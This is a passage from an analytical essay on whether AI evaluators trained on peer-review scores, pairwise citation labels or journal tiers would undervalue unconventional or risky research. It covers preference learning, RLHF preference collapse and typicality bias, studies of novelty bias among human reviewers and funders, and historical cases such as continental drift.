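Suppose two papers both deserve a 7 out of 10, but one is conventional (unconventionality 0) and the other is not (unconventionality 1). Suppose also that the penalty b is half a point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one reviewer each, the unconventional paper gets the higher score about 41% of the time, because the noise is much larger than the penalty. With three reviewers each, this falls to about 34%, and with a hundred, to less than 1%.

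No paper gets a hundred reviews, but training an evaluator on thousands of papers has much the same effect. The evaluator can't predict a reviewer's mood from a paper's text, so its best prediction is the average score for papers of that kind, which still includes the bias b but not the noise. It would therefore rank the conventional paper first every time, whereas three human reviewers with the same bias would leave the other author a one in three chance at each venue.

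The nearest measurement of such a shared bias comes from chatbots. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model a human rating of a chatbot's answer as

rating = true usefulness + α × typicality + noise

Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by how probable a language model finds the text before it is trained as an assistant. To hold usefulness fixed, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the language model. They attribute this to people's preference for what is familiar and easy to process, which is well known in psychology. However, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of α may reflect real usefulness. Unlike chatbot raters, scientists reviewing papers are also supposed to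 look for something new.

Reviewers can collectively mark down an unconventional proposal without being prejudiced against it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem*, argue that democratic voting favours "shallow, lowest common denominator information" over novel or specialised knowledge that few people share. If only one reviewer in three knows the obscure result that makes a strange proposal plausible, the average score mostly reflects the views of the two who don't. Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't reliably solve this, because those who don't know the result may be just as confident as the one who does.

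But averaging also removes individual prejudice. Suppose five reviewers have personal values of b of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so that the first dislikes unconventional work and the last favours it. An unconventional paper sent to the first reviewer loses two points, but an evaluator trained on all five learns an average b of zero and is neutral. If b averages zero across the whole community, the argument that AI evaluators undervalue unconventional work fails at this step, and if the average is negative, consensus training would favour such work. The sign of the average is an empirical question, discussed in the next section. Answering it requires some measure of quality other than the scores, because if unconventional papers are weaker on average, part of the penalty is fair, and the scores alone can't show how much.

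### Accuracy rewards the likelier winner

Even with b at zero, training on pairwise labels can work against risky research. Consider a long shot with a 10% chance of 500 citations and a 90% chance of none, and a safe paper that is certain to get 20. The long shot's expected count is

0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 0 = 50

which is two and a half times the safe paper's. Yet the long shot loses 90% of comparisons, because in nine cases out of ten it ends up with no citations at all. A model rewarded only for correct answers would therefore do best by picking the safe paper every time, even if it knew the exact odds for both.

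If the long shot succeeds with probability p, its expected count is 500p, which is higher than the other paper's 20 when p is above 4%. But it wins most comparisons only if p is above 50%. When p is between 4% and 50%, the most accurate evaluator rejects the paper with the higher expected count.

Scientific Judge has this mismatch in its design. Tong and colleagues define the correct answer for a pair as the paper with the higher expected citations, so the long shot should always win. But their labels come from observed citation counts, which reflect only one of the possible outcomes for each paper. For pairs like this one, 90% of the labels would contradict the definition. The filter on citation gaps wouldn't remove them, since 20 citations against 0 meets both of its conditions. The same paper can appear in several training pairs, but that doesn't help because its citation count is the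 same in each.

Could a model work out the size of the payoff from the pattern of wins and losses? The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the safe paper wins 90% of the time, its score must be 2.2 points higher than the long shot's. The gap would be the same if a successful long shot earned 50,000 citations instead of 500, because the long shot would still lose nine times out of ten. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also points out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair. A single comparison doesn't show how often one paper would beat the other, let alone by how much.

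In principle, training on the citation counts themselves would avoid this. A model that minimises its squared error learns the average outcome, which is 50 citations for the long shot and 20 for the safe paper. But a developer might well take logarithms of the counts first, to stop a few famous papers from dominating the training. That would bring the problem back, because the average of ln(1 + citations) is 0.62 for the long shot and 3.04 for the safe paper.

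Whether the safe choice is a mistake depends on who is choosing. An editor with one free slot who wants a paper that people will use could reasonably prefer the safe one. The safe choice looks much worse for a funder with a hundred grants to give. A hundred safe projects yield 2,000 citations, while a hundred long shots average 5,000 in total and, if they succeed or fail independently, beat the safe total about 98% of the time. An evaluator that compares projects two at a time would still turn down all hundred long shots.

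This argument assumes that the evaluator can't tell in advance which long shots will succeed. An evaluator that could would favour those papers, and Scientific Judge's accuracy of over 80% on papers from 2025 suggests that a good deal about early citations is predictable. The argument is about risk rather than novelty, so a conventional but risky experiment would be marked down and a novel paper with a dependable audience would not. Training for agreement can also favour a risky paper over a safe one with a higher expected citation count. A paper with a 60% chance of 25 citations and otherwise none has an expected count of only 15, but it beats the safe paper in 60% of comparisons.

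### What happens to disagreement

Reviewers often disagree, and a single score hides the disagreement. A paper that everyone rates 6.5 can have the same average as one that some reviewers love and others dislike. Pairwise labels lose more information because they also leave out how strongly each person feels.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this using the idea of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the model's training data. Its example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on which answers users prefer, it learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the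 answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. The hidden context here is the user's income. In peer review, it could be each reviewer's school of thought.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of A = the average, over all the options, of the probability that people prefer A

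The rule counts how often an option wins but not by how much. Suppose a hundred scientists rate two papers. All of them give the orthodox paper a 6. Thirty give the unorthodox paper a 10, and the other seventy give it a 5. The unorthodox paper has the higher average, 6.5, but preference learning ranks the orthodox paper first because seventy scientists prefer it.

The same paper includes an experiment that closely resembles the long-shot example. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth exactly its own value, while an option at 0.8 or above has an equal chance of being worth double its value or nothing. Every option's expected worth therefore equals its own value, so the risky options are the best on average. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than expected worth. The formula gives the risky option at 0.9 a Borda count of 0.5, the same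 as a safe option worth only 0.4.

More data doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the options' average worth from comparisons alone, even with unlimited samples. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter β that sets how reliably people choose the option they value more. If each person makes one comparison, there are cases in which any method loses a factor of at least

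(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

compared with the best achievable average. For β = 5, the factor is about 2.5, so people end up with about 40% of the value they could have had. Standard preference learning has a worse guarantee, with a worst-case loss of roughly β or more. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how common they are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that preference learning ranks options correctly, even when people disagree, if opinions about every option scatter around its average in the same way. The mechanism can therefore work against unconventional papers only if opinions about them scatter differently from opinions about other papers.

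Several studies have looked for such a difference and mostly haven't found one. *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022) tested whether novel papers split reviewers and then fail because selective journals want a consensus, using reviews from the biology journal *Cell* and a group of physics journals. Reviewers disagreed at about the same rate at every level of novelty. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. They tested many factors, including characteristics of the application, and most of the effects they found on reviewer agreement were small.

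It's also unclear whether disagreement among reviewers is a sign of promise. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* followed 227 funded applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Those with better average scores earned more citations, but the amount of disagreement made no difference. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that disagreement is a good sign. Papers that drew stronger criticism in the first round were more likely to have one reviewer who dissented from the others, and demanding review went with higher impact. But neither study covers divisive work that reviewers turned down, because all of the papers were eventually published and all of the applications were funded.

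These results make it less plausible that reviewer disagreement is a general marker of unconventional work. Unconventional work could still tend to attract a few enthusiasts who are outvoted by a lukewarm majority. The results don't rule this out, because they measure how far apart the reviewers were and not which side was in the minority. Scores of 5, 5 and 10 have the same standard deviation as scores of 5, 10 and 10, but only the first set fits this pattern.

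### Preference collapse

Further training can make a model favour the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is small. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots on people's preferences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the first earns a slightly higher reward. A model trained only to maximise reward will then give the first answer every time, so the preferences of the 49% have no effect on its output.

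Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to the "reference" model they started from. But Xiao and colleagues show that this penalty is itself a source of bias, because it passes the reference model's own habits on to the trained model. For a choice between answers A and B, with the penalty at a standard strength, the trained model gives A with probability

ref(A) × pref(A) / [ref(A) × pref(A) + ref(B) × pref(B)]

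where ref is how often the reference model gives each answer and pref is the share of people who prefer it. Suppose that 60% of people prefer an unconventional research idea to a conventional one, but the reference model proposes the unconventional idea only one time in ten. After training, the model proposes it only 14% of the time. This happens even if the developer has measured people's preferences perfectly. If the reference model never gives one of the two answers, the trained model never gives it either, however many people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. They report that it occurs in practice, since in their experiments with the model Llama-2-7B the reference probabilities were often close to 0 or 1.

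This theory is about models that generate answers, which includes Scientific Judge, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to answer "A" or "B". Tong and colleagues set the strength of the penalty at only 0.03. Suppose that, among pairs that look alike to the model, A has more citations 60% of the time, and that the untrained model had no preference. In the standard theory, the odds of answering A then become e^(0.2/0.03), or nearly 800 to 1. This is only a rough guide, because their algorithm also rescales the rewards within each group of answers. But it suggests how a paper that would lose 60% of such comparisons can get the same verdict as one that would lose 99%. The difference matters to a journal that uses the verdicts to decide which papers a human should read.

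The consequences may be greater when an evaluator is used to train a model that proposes research. Tong and colleagues trained their idea generator, Scientific Thinker, by having it write eight ideas about the same paper and using a version of Scientific Judge to compare every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, in effect a Borda count within the group. An idea that loses every comparison gets zero reward, however large its possible payoff. Tong and colleagues list better recognition of "distinctive and diverse research ideas" as future work.

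A preference for typical answers would add to this effect. Under the model of Zhang and colleagues, training raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of that preference and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model proposes two equally good ideas 60% and 40% of the time, the split after training is 69% to 31% when α equals β, and 92% to 8% when α is five times β.

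### Rare kinds of work and the pull of the familiar

An evaluator that has seen thousands of ordinary papers and only a handful of some unusual kind has to judge the next unusual one partly by its resemblance to the ordinary ones. Statisticians have a simple formula for combining the two sources of information:

estimate = w × (average of the rare kind) + (1 − w) × (average of the familiar work it resembles), with w = n / (n + k)

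where n is the number of examples of the rare kind and k sets how much evidence it takes to override the familiar pattern. Suppose papers of the rare kind deserve an 8 on average, the familiar papers they resemble deserve a 5, and k is 45. With five examples, w is 0.1 and the estimate is 5.3. With 955 examples, it is 7.9. A language model doesn't compute this formula, but any learner with few examples has to rely on some pattern it has learned elsewhere.

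The formula can also favour unconventional work. If the rare kind deserves only a 3, five examples give an estimate of 4.8, which is too high. Because of this pull towards the familiar, unusual work scores too low if it is better than it looks and too high if it is worse. If most unconventional papers are weak, the evaluator might overrate the typical one while underrating the few that matter most.

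Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on unfamiliar material by training versions of it on computer science papers alone and evaluating them on other fields. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 70.9% on physics, up from 64.4% before training, but below the 81.2% of the version whose training data included physics. A different 32-billion-parameter model scored almost the same without physics in its training (79.1%) as with it (79.4%). So much of what a model learns in one field can transfer to another. However, a paper that breaks with its own field's methods may have no close precedent anywhere, unlike an ordinary physics paper, which is unfamiliar only to a model trained on other fields.

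AI judges may also favour text that they can easily predict. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all the models they tested gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, whether or not the model had written the answer. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a similar "familiar knowledge bias". When a question touches on a common saying or a well-known fact, AI judges tend to favour an answer that repeats the familiar material over one that does exactly what the question asked.

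It isn't clear that training makes this preference stronger. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the stories 7% to 9% less surprising per word fragment in one family and about 24% in the other. But when the judges were asked which story was better, their preference for predictable stories hardly changed. The best estimate of the increase was below one percentage point for every trained judge, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 5 points even for the pairs that differed most. In one of the two families, the estimates leaned slightly towards the less predictable story at every stage.

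The training did damage the judges in another way. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was "more creative", the trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, and one picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. A developer who hopes to protect unconventional research by telling an evaluator to reward creativity should first check that it can judge creativity. Still, these were small models judging fiction, and none had consensus training. Training on citations or journal tiers could affect a judge's preferences differently, because it directly rewards particular verdicts on research.

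### What perfect data and a stronger model would change

If a developer had unlimited labels like today's and a model that could learn everything in them, there would be enough examples of any kind of work that recurs, such as replications or studies with unusual methods. There would still be too few examples for judging work that is the first of its kind.

Any bias that reviewers share would also remain, and the evaluator would reproduce it more exactly. Only labels free of that bias would remove it, and even those wouldn't help long shots if they recorded only which paper won. A stronger model might predict more of the successes, but it would still reject every long shot that it correctly gave a 10% chance of winning. For the same reason, a minority's strong enthusiasm would count for no more than a majority's mild preference. To change that, the developer would have to record how much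 people value each paper, or reward the evaluator for something other than naming the winner.

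## Whether human reviewers and funders undervalue novel work

An AI evaluator can inherit a bias against unconventional work only if the judgments it learns from are biased, and scientists' judgments are not consistently biased against such work. Review panels seem to mark down the most novel research proposals, though the best study of this is small. Journals mostly don't mark down novel papers, and review scores at one large AI conference are unrelated to how disruptive the papers turned out to be. Highly novel papers are cited less than other papers for the first few years and more after that.

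### What reviewers get right

Reviewers' scores predict success on average. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes two studies of this. Li and Agha found in 2015 that, among proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), those with better review scores produced more highly cited research. They had no outcomes for the proposals that NIH rejected. Card and DellaVigna could also track rejected papers, because economists often post drafts before publication. Reviewers' recommendations predicted which papers would be among the 2% most cited. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews received more citations, so the link isn't just a result of exposure in a top journal.

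Journals also judge manuscripts well on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* followed rejected manuscripts to the journals that eventually published them, and found that the manuscripts gained only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in those journals.

The usual counterexample is a study by Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), which tracked 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The journals accepted 62 papers and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the accepted papers drew more citations on average than the rejected ones, and papers rejected after peer review drew more than those editors rejected without it. But the journals rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of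 them without review.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. The journals accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that were eventually published anywhere. If they had picked those 62 by lottery, they would still have missed all 14 about one time in three. They clearly did better than a lottery overall, which makes the misses more surprising, but 14 papers is a small sample. Some of them may also have suited a specialist journal better, and a highly cited paper need not be unconventional. EASE's *B* (2016), a digest of research on peer review, summarises the study's suggestion that strategies which raise the average quality of published work may also raise the risk of rejecting "unconventional or outstanding work". This is plausible because an editor who rejects everything doubtful will lose some of the best papers along with many of the worst. But someone would have to measure how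 unconventional the rejected papers were to show that this happens.

### Research proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, came closest to an experiment on how reviewers treat novelty. They redesigned the first round of an American medical school's seed-grant competition for research ideas on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores.

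A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million papers. After adjusting for other characteristics of the proposal and its author, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. That is a large effect, about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6 points). Most of the effect came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

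Because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals, the study can estimate how an evaluator's expertise affects scores. It can't do the same for novelty, which nobody can assign to a proposal at random. Evaluators scored proposals close to their own field roughly a point lower than distant ones. The gap was no larger for novel proposals than for others, which suggests that specialists weren't protecting their turf. Boudreau and colleagues think experts gave lower scores because they notice more flaws.

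The novelty estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without any, the difference between the most and least novel proposals was 0.25 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their controls remove confounding, and report that adding more of them generally made the estimate more negative. They may be right, but the adjusted estimate uses only 689 scores, for applicants from the medical school itself. With about 14 evaluators per proposal, that is around 50 proposals. The controls also include indicators for individual keywords, and the novelty measure is based on the same keywords. Given the small sample and this overlap, an estimate that grows tenfold after adjustment needs replication before anyone relies on it.

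The study also didn't measure the quality of any proposal. Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average, in which case some of the penalty would be fair. Later writers often drop this caveat. Mangalam (2025), in *Breaking the gatekeepers*, cites the study as showing that reviewers prefer the less novel of two proposals "of equal quality", which it couldn't have shown without measuring quality.

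The same humped pattern appears in other settings. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of panels that choose research and development projects, reports that some novelty increased the share of its requested funding that a project received, but that panels selected against too much novelty. So extremely novel work probably does fare worse, though how much worse is very uncertain.

Rejection also has greater consequences for proposals than for papers. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that authors abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them, while about 80% of the manuscripts that the three medical journals rejected appeared elsewhere. A project abandoned after a funding rejection produces no paper, journal placement or citations, so it is missing from nearly all the data that developers use for consensus training.

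### Journal decisions

*Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of submissions to 49 journals, found no general bias against novelty. It covers 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical science journals in 2018. Because the publishers shared their files on rejected manuscripts, the study avoids the main weakness of research on published papers, where a journal's mistakes are mostly invisible. It measured novelty by unusual pairs of references, using the method of Uzzi and colleagues. The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts overall, and they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6 points).

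However, the same analysis also scored how conventional most of a manuscript's references were, and this mattered more than novelty. The journals accepted the most conventional fifth of manuscripts 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* accepted the more conventional manuscripts less often. Manuscripts with mostly standard references and a few unusual pairings did best, and Uzzi and colleagues found the same mixture among highly cited papers. On these figures, a manuscript that was unusual throughout would have been about 14 points less likely to be accepted than one that was conventional throughout. The claim that there is no bias against novelty is therefore true of work with a novel element, but could be quite misleading about work that departs from its field in most respects.

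Most of the preference for novel manuscripts came from editors. They sent the most novel fifth out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the gap was 14.5 points. They also accepted novel manuscripts more often than others with equally enthusiastic reviews. Across all the journals with review data, reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty, although reviewers for the physical science journals favoured it somewhat. An evaluator trained only on reviewers' recommendations would therefore miss most of the preference for novelty.

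Studies disagree about where novel papers get published. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined 661,643 articles from 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals with little in common. About 89% of papers had no such pair. They called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field. They then compared journals by impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive in a year. After they adjusted for field, number of authors, number of references and international collaboration, highly novel papers appeared in journals with an impact factor about 17% lower than the journals that published comparable papers with no new pairs. Before the adjustment, novel papers appeared in journals with higher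 impact factors on average. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether higher-impact journals rejected the novel papers or never received them.

In *The Right Job and the Job Right*, Carayol, Lahatte and Llopis (2019) reached the opposite conclusion after analyzing more than ten million articles published between 1999 and 2013. They measured a paper's novelty by how rarely other papers in its field used the same pairs of keywords, and found that novel papers were more likely to appear in top journals.

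The two measures pick out different papers, which may explain the conflict. About 96% of the new journal pairs that Wang and colleagues found crossed disciplinary boundaries, whereas Carayol and colleagues looked for rare combinations within a field. Top journals might be more receptive to new approaches to their own field's problems than to work that brings in ideas from other fields. *Is novel research worth doing?* reports a result that fits this explanation. Manuscripts that cited an unusually wide range of journals were less likely to be accepted, by 4.6% for each standard deviation of breadth, though this effect came mostly from *Cell Reports*. If this explanation is right, these verdicts disadvantage interdisciplinary work more than novel work in general.

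Journal decisions also reflect things that have little to do with novelty. The University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals* describes how researchers there and at the University of Colorado analysed more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances* from 2015 to 2020. The journals accepted 11.6% of manuscripts with corresponding authors at the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% of those from the least prestigious. Papers with ten or more authors were three times as likely to be accepted as papers with five or fewer. The researchers stress that these are only associations, because they couldn't assess the manuscripts themselves, and better-funded groups may well do better work.

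### Judging work before and after it is done

Grant panels and journals might treat novelty differently simply because they judge at different times. *Is novel research worth doing?* offers a model of this by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom as one explanation for its results. In the model, a study is more valuable the more its results change what scientists believe. A panel has to forecast that change from its own current beliefs (*ex ante* review), whereas a journal can look at the results (*ex post* review).

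A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a scientist has private reasons to think that a strange hypothesis is 80% likely to be true, while reviewers put it at 10%. A decisive experiment would move the reviewers' belief up by 90 points if the hypothesis is true and down by 10 points if it is false. The reviewers therefore expect a shift of

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 points

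but the scientist expects

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 points

A second experiment tests a question where everybody thinks the odds are even, so either result will move beliefs by 50 points. A panel that wants to learn as much as possible would fund this experiment, since 50 is more than 18. A scientist who only has to convince a journal afterwards would choose the strange hypothesis, since 74 is more than 50. They disagree without anyone being prejudiced against novelty, because the reviewers don't share the scientist's reasons for optimism and there are no results to persuade them before the experiment.

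The argument depends on the scientist knowing something that the reviewers don't. If the true probability is 10% and the scientist is merely overconfident, the panel's figure of 18 is correct and it should fund the other project. Scientists with strange hypotheses are surely often overconfident. Still, the model predicts that panels will reject some good long shots that journals would gladly have published, which is roughly the pattern in the studies above. Those studies aren't a clean test of the model, because they also differ in field, measure of novelty and reviewers.

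The model implies that AI evaluators could overrate risky proposals, although the usual worry is that they underrate them. Some developers already judge proposals with evaluators trained on journal placements and citations, which reflect judgments of finished work. The risky projects that get published are mainly the ones that worked, so training data drawn only from published papers contains few of the failures.

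### Citations come late

Citations also measure a paper's reception after publication, but how well novel papers do depends on when the citations are counted. Wang and colleagues tracked the 2001 papers in their sample for 15 years. When citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than papers with no new pairs to be among the top 1% most cited in their field. From the fourth year on, they were more likely to be, and the advantage kept growing. After 15 years, their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher, which raises a 1% chance to about 1.6%. Moderately novel papers had no clear advantage until the ninth year.

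Highly novel papers owed their eventual success to other fields. Even after 15 years, they were no more likely than other papers to be among the most cited within their own field, but their odds of being among the most cited by other fields were 95% higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers in a paper's own field may resist the new approach, though any paper also takes longer to reach readers in another discipline. Publication in a high-impact journal did not remove the delay in recognition.

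These papers also had 15% higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth of their field instead of the middle, compared with 18% higher odds of landing in the most-cited tenth. This result depends on the measure. Carayol and colleagues found that, among published papers, novelty within a field raised citations by more than 40% and made citations less risky.

The higher average long-run success of novel papers doesn't prove that journals were biased against them. Journals may have held novel papers to a higher standard, but the same advantage could appear if every paper faced the same standard. Novel papers vary more in how well they do, and when a group is more spread out, the papers that meet a fixed standard have a higher average. A fair test would compare the novel and conventional papers that were only just accepted.

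### Blind to disruption or biased against it

All of these studies concern novelty, which anyone can measure from a manuscript. Whether a paper is disruptive becomes clear only later. Reviewers may be biased against disruptive papers, or they may be unable to identify them.

Suppose a conference accepts 300 of the 1,000 papers it receives, and 100 of the 1,000 will go on to redirect their field. If reviewers' decisions don't depend on whether a paper is disruptive, they would accept about 30 of those 100, the same 30% as for everything else. Reviewers biased against disruptive papers might accept 15. An evaluator trained on the biased reviewers' decisions could learn to mark such papers down, while one trained on the unbiased reviewers' decisions would learn neither to favor nor to penalize them.

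Review scores at ICLR appear unrelated to how disruptive a paper turns out to be. Huang compared the scores with the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure (EDM), which estimates how far a paper turned later research in a new direction. The correlation between a paper's average review score and its EDM was −0.003. None of the score-based measures he tried, including reviewer disagreement, had a correlation above 0.005 in absolute value. Accepted papers had an average EDM of 0.760 and rejected papers 0.762. Rejected papers were slightly more likely to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3% against 9.5%). Huang doesn't take this as a failure of peer review, since reviewers may be selecting for rigour and immediate contribution, which have little to do with long-run influence.

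Limits in the data may make reviewers look less able to recognize such work than they are. Of 24,900 rejected submissions, 71% never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. If authors mostly gave up on their weaker papers, the rejected papers that Huang could measure were better than rejected papers in general, which would understate the reviewers' skill. EDM is also a noisy measure, especially for recent papers, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. Still, the observed correlation is so small that the true one would probably be tiny even if it were several times larger.

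A correlation of zero doesn't quite prove that reviewers are unbiased. If disruptive papers were also better in ways that reviewers reward, they should have scored above average, so an average score would mean that reviewers had penalized them. Checking this would require a separate measure of quality, which the study of grant proposals also lacked.

Huang concludes that reviewers reward fashionable topics and penalise niche ones, but his evidence doesn't establish this. For each paper, he subtracted its percentile for review scores from its percentile for EDM and called the difference the review gap. The average gap was +0.15 for papers that connected separate topics, +0.19 for papers on quantum machine learning, and −0.27 for papers on generating video from text. Reviewers who gave every topic the same average score would also produce gaps like these. For example, if papers that connect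 topics averaged the 65th percentile for EDM and reviewers put them at the 50th, the same as all other papers, the gap would be +0.15 without any penalty. To show bias, one would need to know that reviewers scored these papers lower than others of similar quality, which the gap can't show.

### What this means for each training signal

Review scores from journals and conferences show little bias against novelty. Reviewers' recommendations were roughly neutral towards unusual combinations at the journals and towards disruptiveness at ICLR. An evaluator trained on them would probably be neutral too, unless the training itself introduced a bias. Grant proposal scores are a greater concern. An evaluator trained on a funder's past scores could well penalize the most novel proposals.

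Review scores in general are also unstable. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect). On a scale from 0 to 10, a researcher's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. When Zhang and colleagues tuned an evaluator to the first set of ratings, the ideas it chose seemed better at first, but the improvement disappeared once they accounted for the shift in the researchers' standards. So a developer who wants to know how a community sees unconventional work needs many reviewers, and preferably reviews from more than one period.

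Journal tiers are harder to interpret. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest a penalty for novelty after adjusting for the length of reference lists and the size of teams, but without those adjustments, novel papers were in the better journals. A model trained on tiers doesn't make these adjustments. The evaluators that Gong and colleagues trained couldn't have made them, because they were given a short pitch with no reference list or authors. The larger risk may be that a model learns which topics the top journals favour. Early in the pandemic, for example, *Science* was nearly six times more likely to publish a paper on immunology or RNA than one on the social and political side of COVID-19. Such a model might rate an unconventional paper on a favoured topic highly and an excellent one on an unfavoured topic poorly.

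Early citations show the clearest bias against highly novel work. This bias would exist even if every reader were fair, because researchers in other fields take time to find a paper. Scientific Judge's training data run up to 2024, so the newest papers in it had been out for less than three years when Tong and colleagues published their work in 2026. Those papers' labels are the most likely to be wrong. A developer could leave them out, but the model would then have less information about current research.

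Late citations favor novel papers, provided that the developer counts citations from every field. Counting only those from the paper's own field would remove most of the advantage. Over 15 years, highly novel papers averaged about 16% more citations than comparable papers with no new pairs, but their citation counts also varied more. If a few enormous successes account for the higher average, it would hardly show up in pairwise labels, which record only which of two papers was cited more, and novel papers may not win most of those comparisons. Another drawback is that 15-year citation counts are available in 2026 only for papers from 2011 or earlier, which predate most of the machine learning methods now in use.

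## Historical cases of important work first rejected or ignored

Reviewers who judge novel work fairly on average can still reject a few extremely valuable discoveries. People who worry about this usually cite famous cases, and six of the best known follow. Historians have corrected the popular version of several. The corrections matter because an idea that colleagues accepted at once, or doubted for good reasons, is weak evidence that scientists undervalue unconventional work.

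### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Geologists already knew that distant continents had matching coastlines, rocks and fossils. Many explained the fossils by supposing that land between the continents had sunk as the Earth cooled and shrank. But gravity measurements had shown that continents float on denser rock, so a continent could not sink and become ocean floor. Wegener's theory fitted both the fossils and the gravity measurements.

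Geologists debated continental drift through the 1920s, and most American geologists rejected it with some hostility. William Scott, a geology professor at Princeton, called it "utter damned rot" in 1923, according to The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016). The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that the Earth's crust was too rigid for continents to move, and he opposed the idea until his death in 1989.

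The historian Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says the usual explanation for the rejection, that Wegener had no mechanism to move the continents, is false. Geologists proposed several mechanisms at the time. Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactive elements drives slow currents in the mantle, the hot rock beneath the crust, and that these currents carry the continents. Many geologists thought he had found the cause, and his account is broadly the one geologists accept today.

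Oreskes traces American hostility to drift to commitments that predate the debate. American geologists prided themselves on weighing several hypotheses against the evidence, and thought Wegener had picked a theory and then looked for support. Their model of floating continents predicted gravity across the United States very precisely, and drift seemed to contradict it. They also interpreted the Earth's past by analogy with its present, which looked unsafe if continents had moved between climate zones. Pellegrini (2019) notes that some other historians instead blame American chauvinism. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the papers against Wegener at a famous 1926 symposium were not strong enough to justify rejecting drift.

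Some objections were sound, though. The forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. He also believed Greenland was moving metres a year, when continents move 3 to 10 centimetres.

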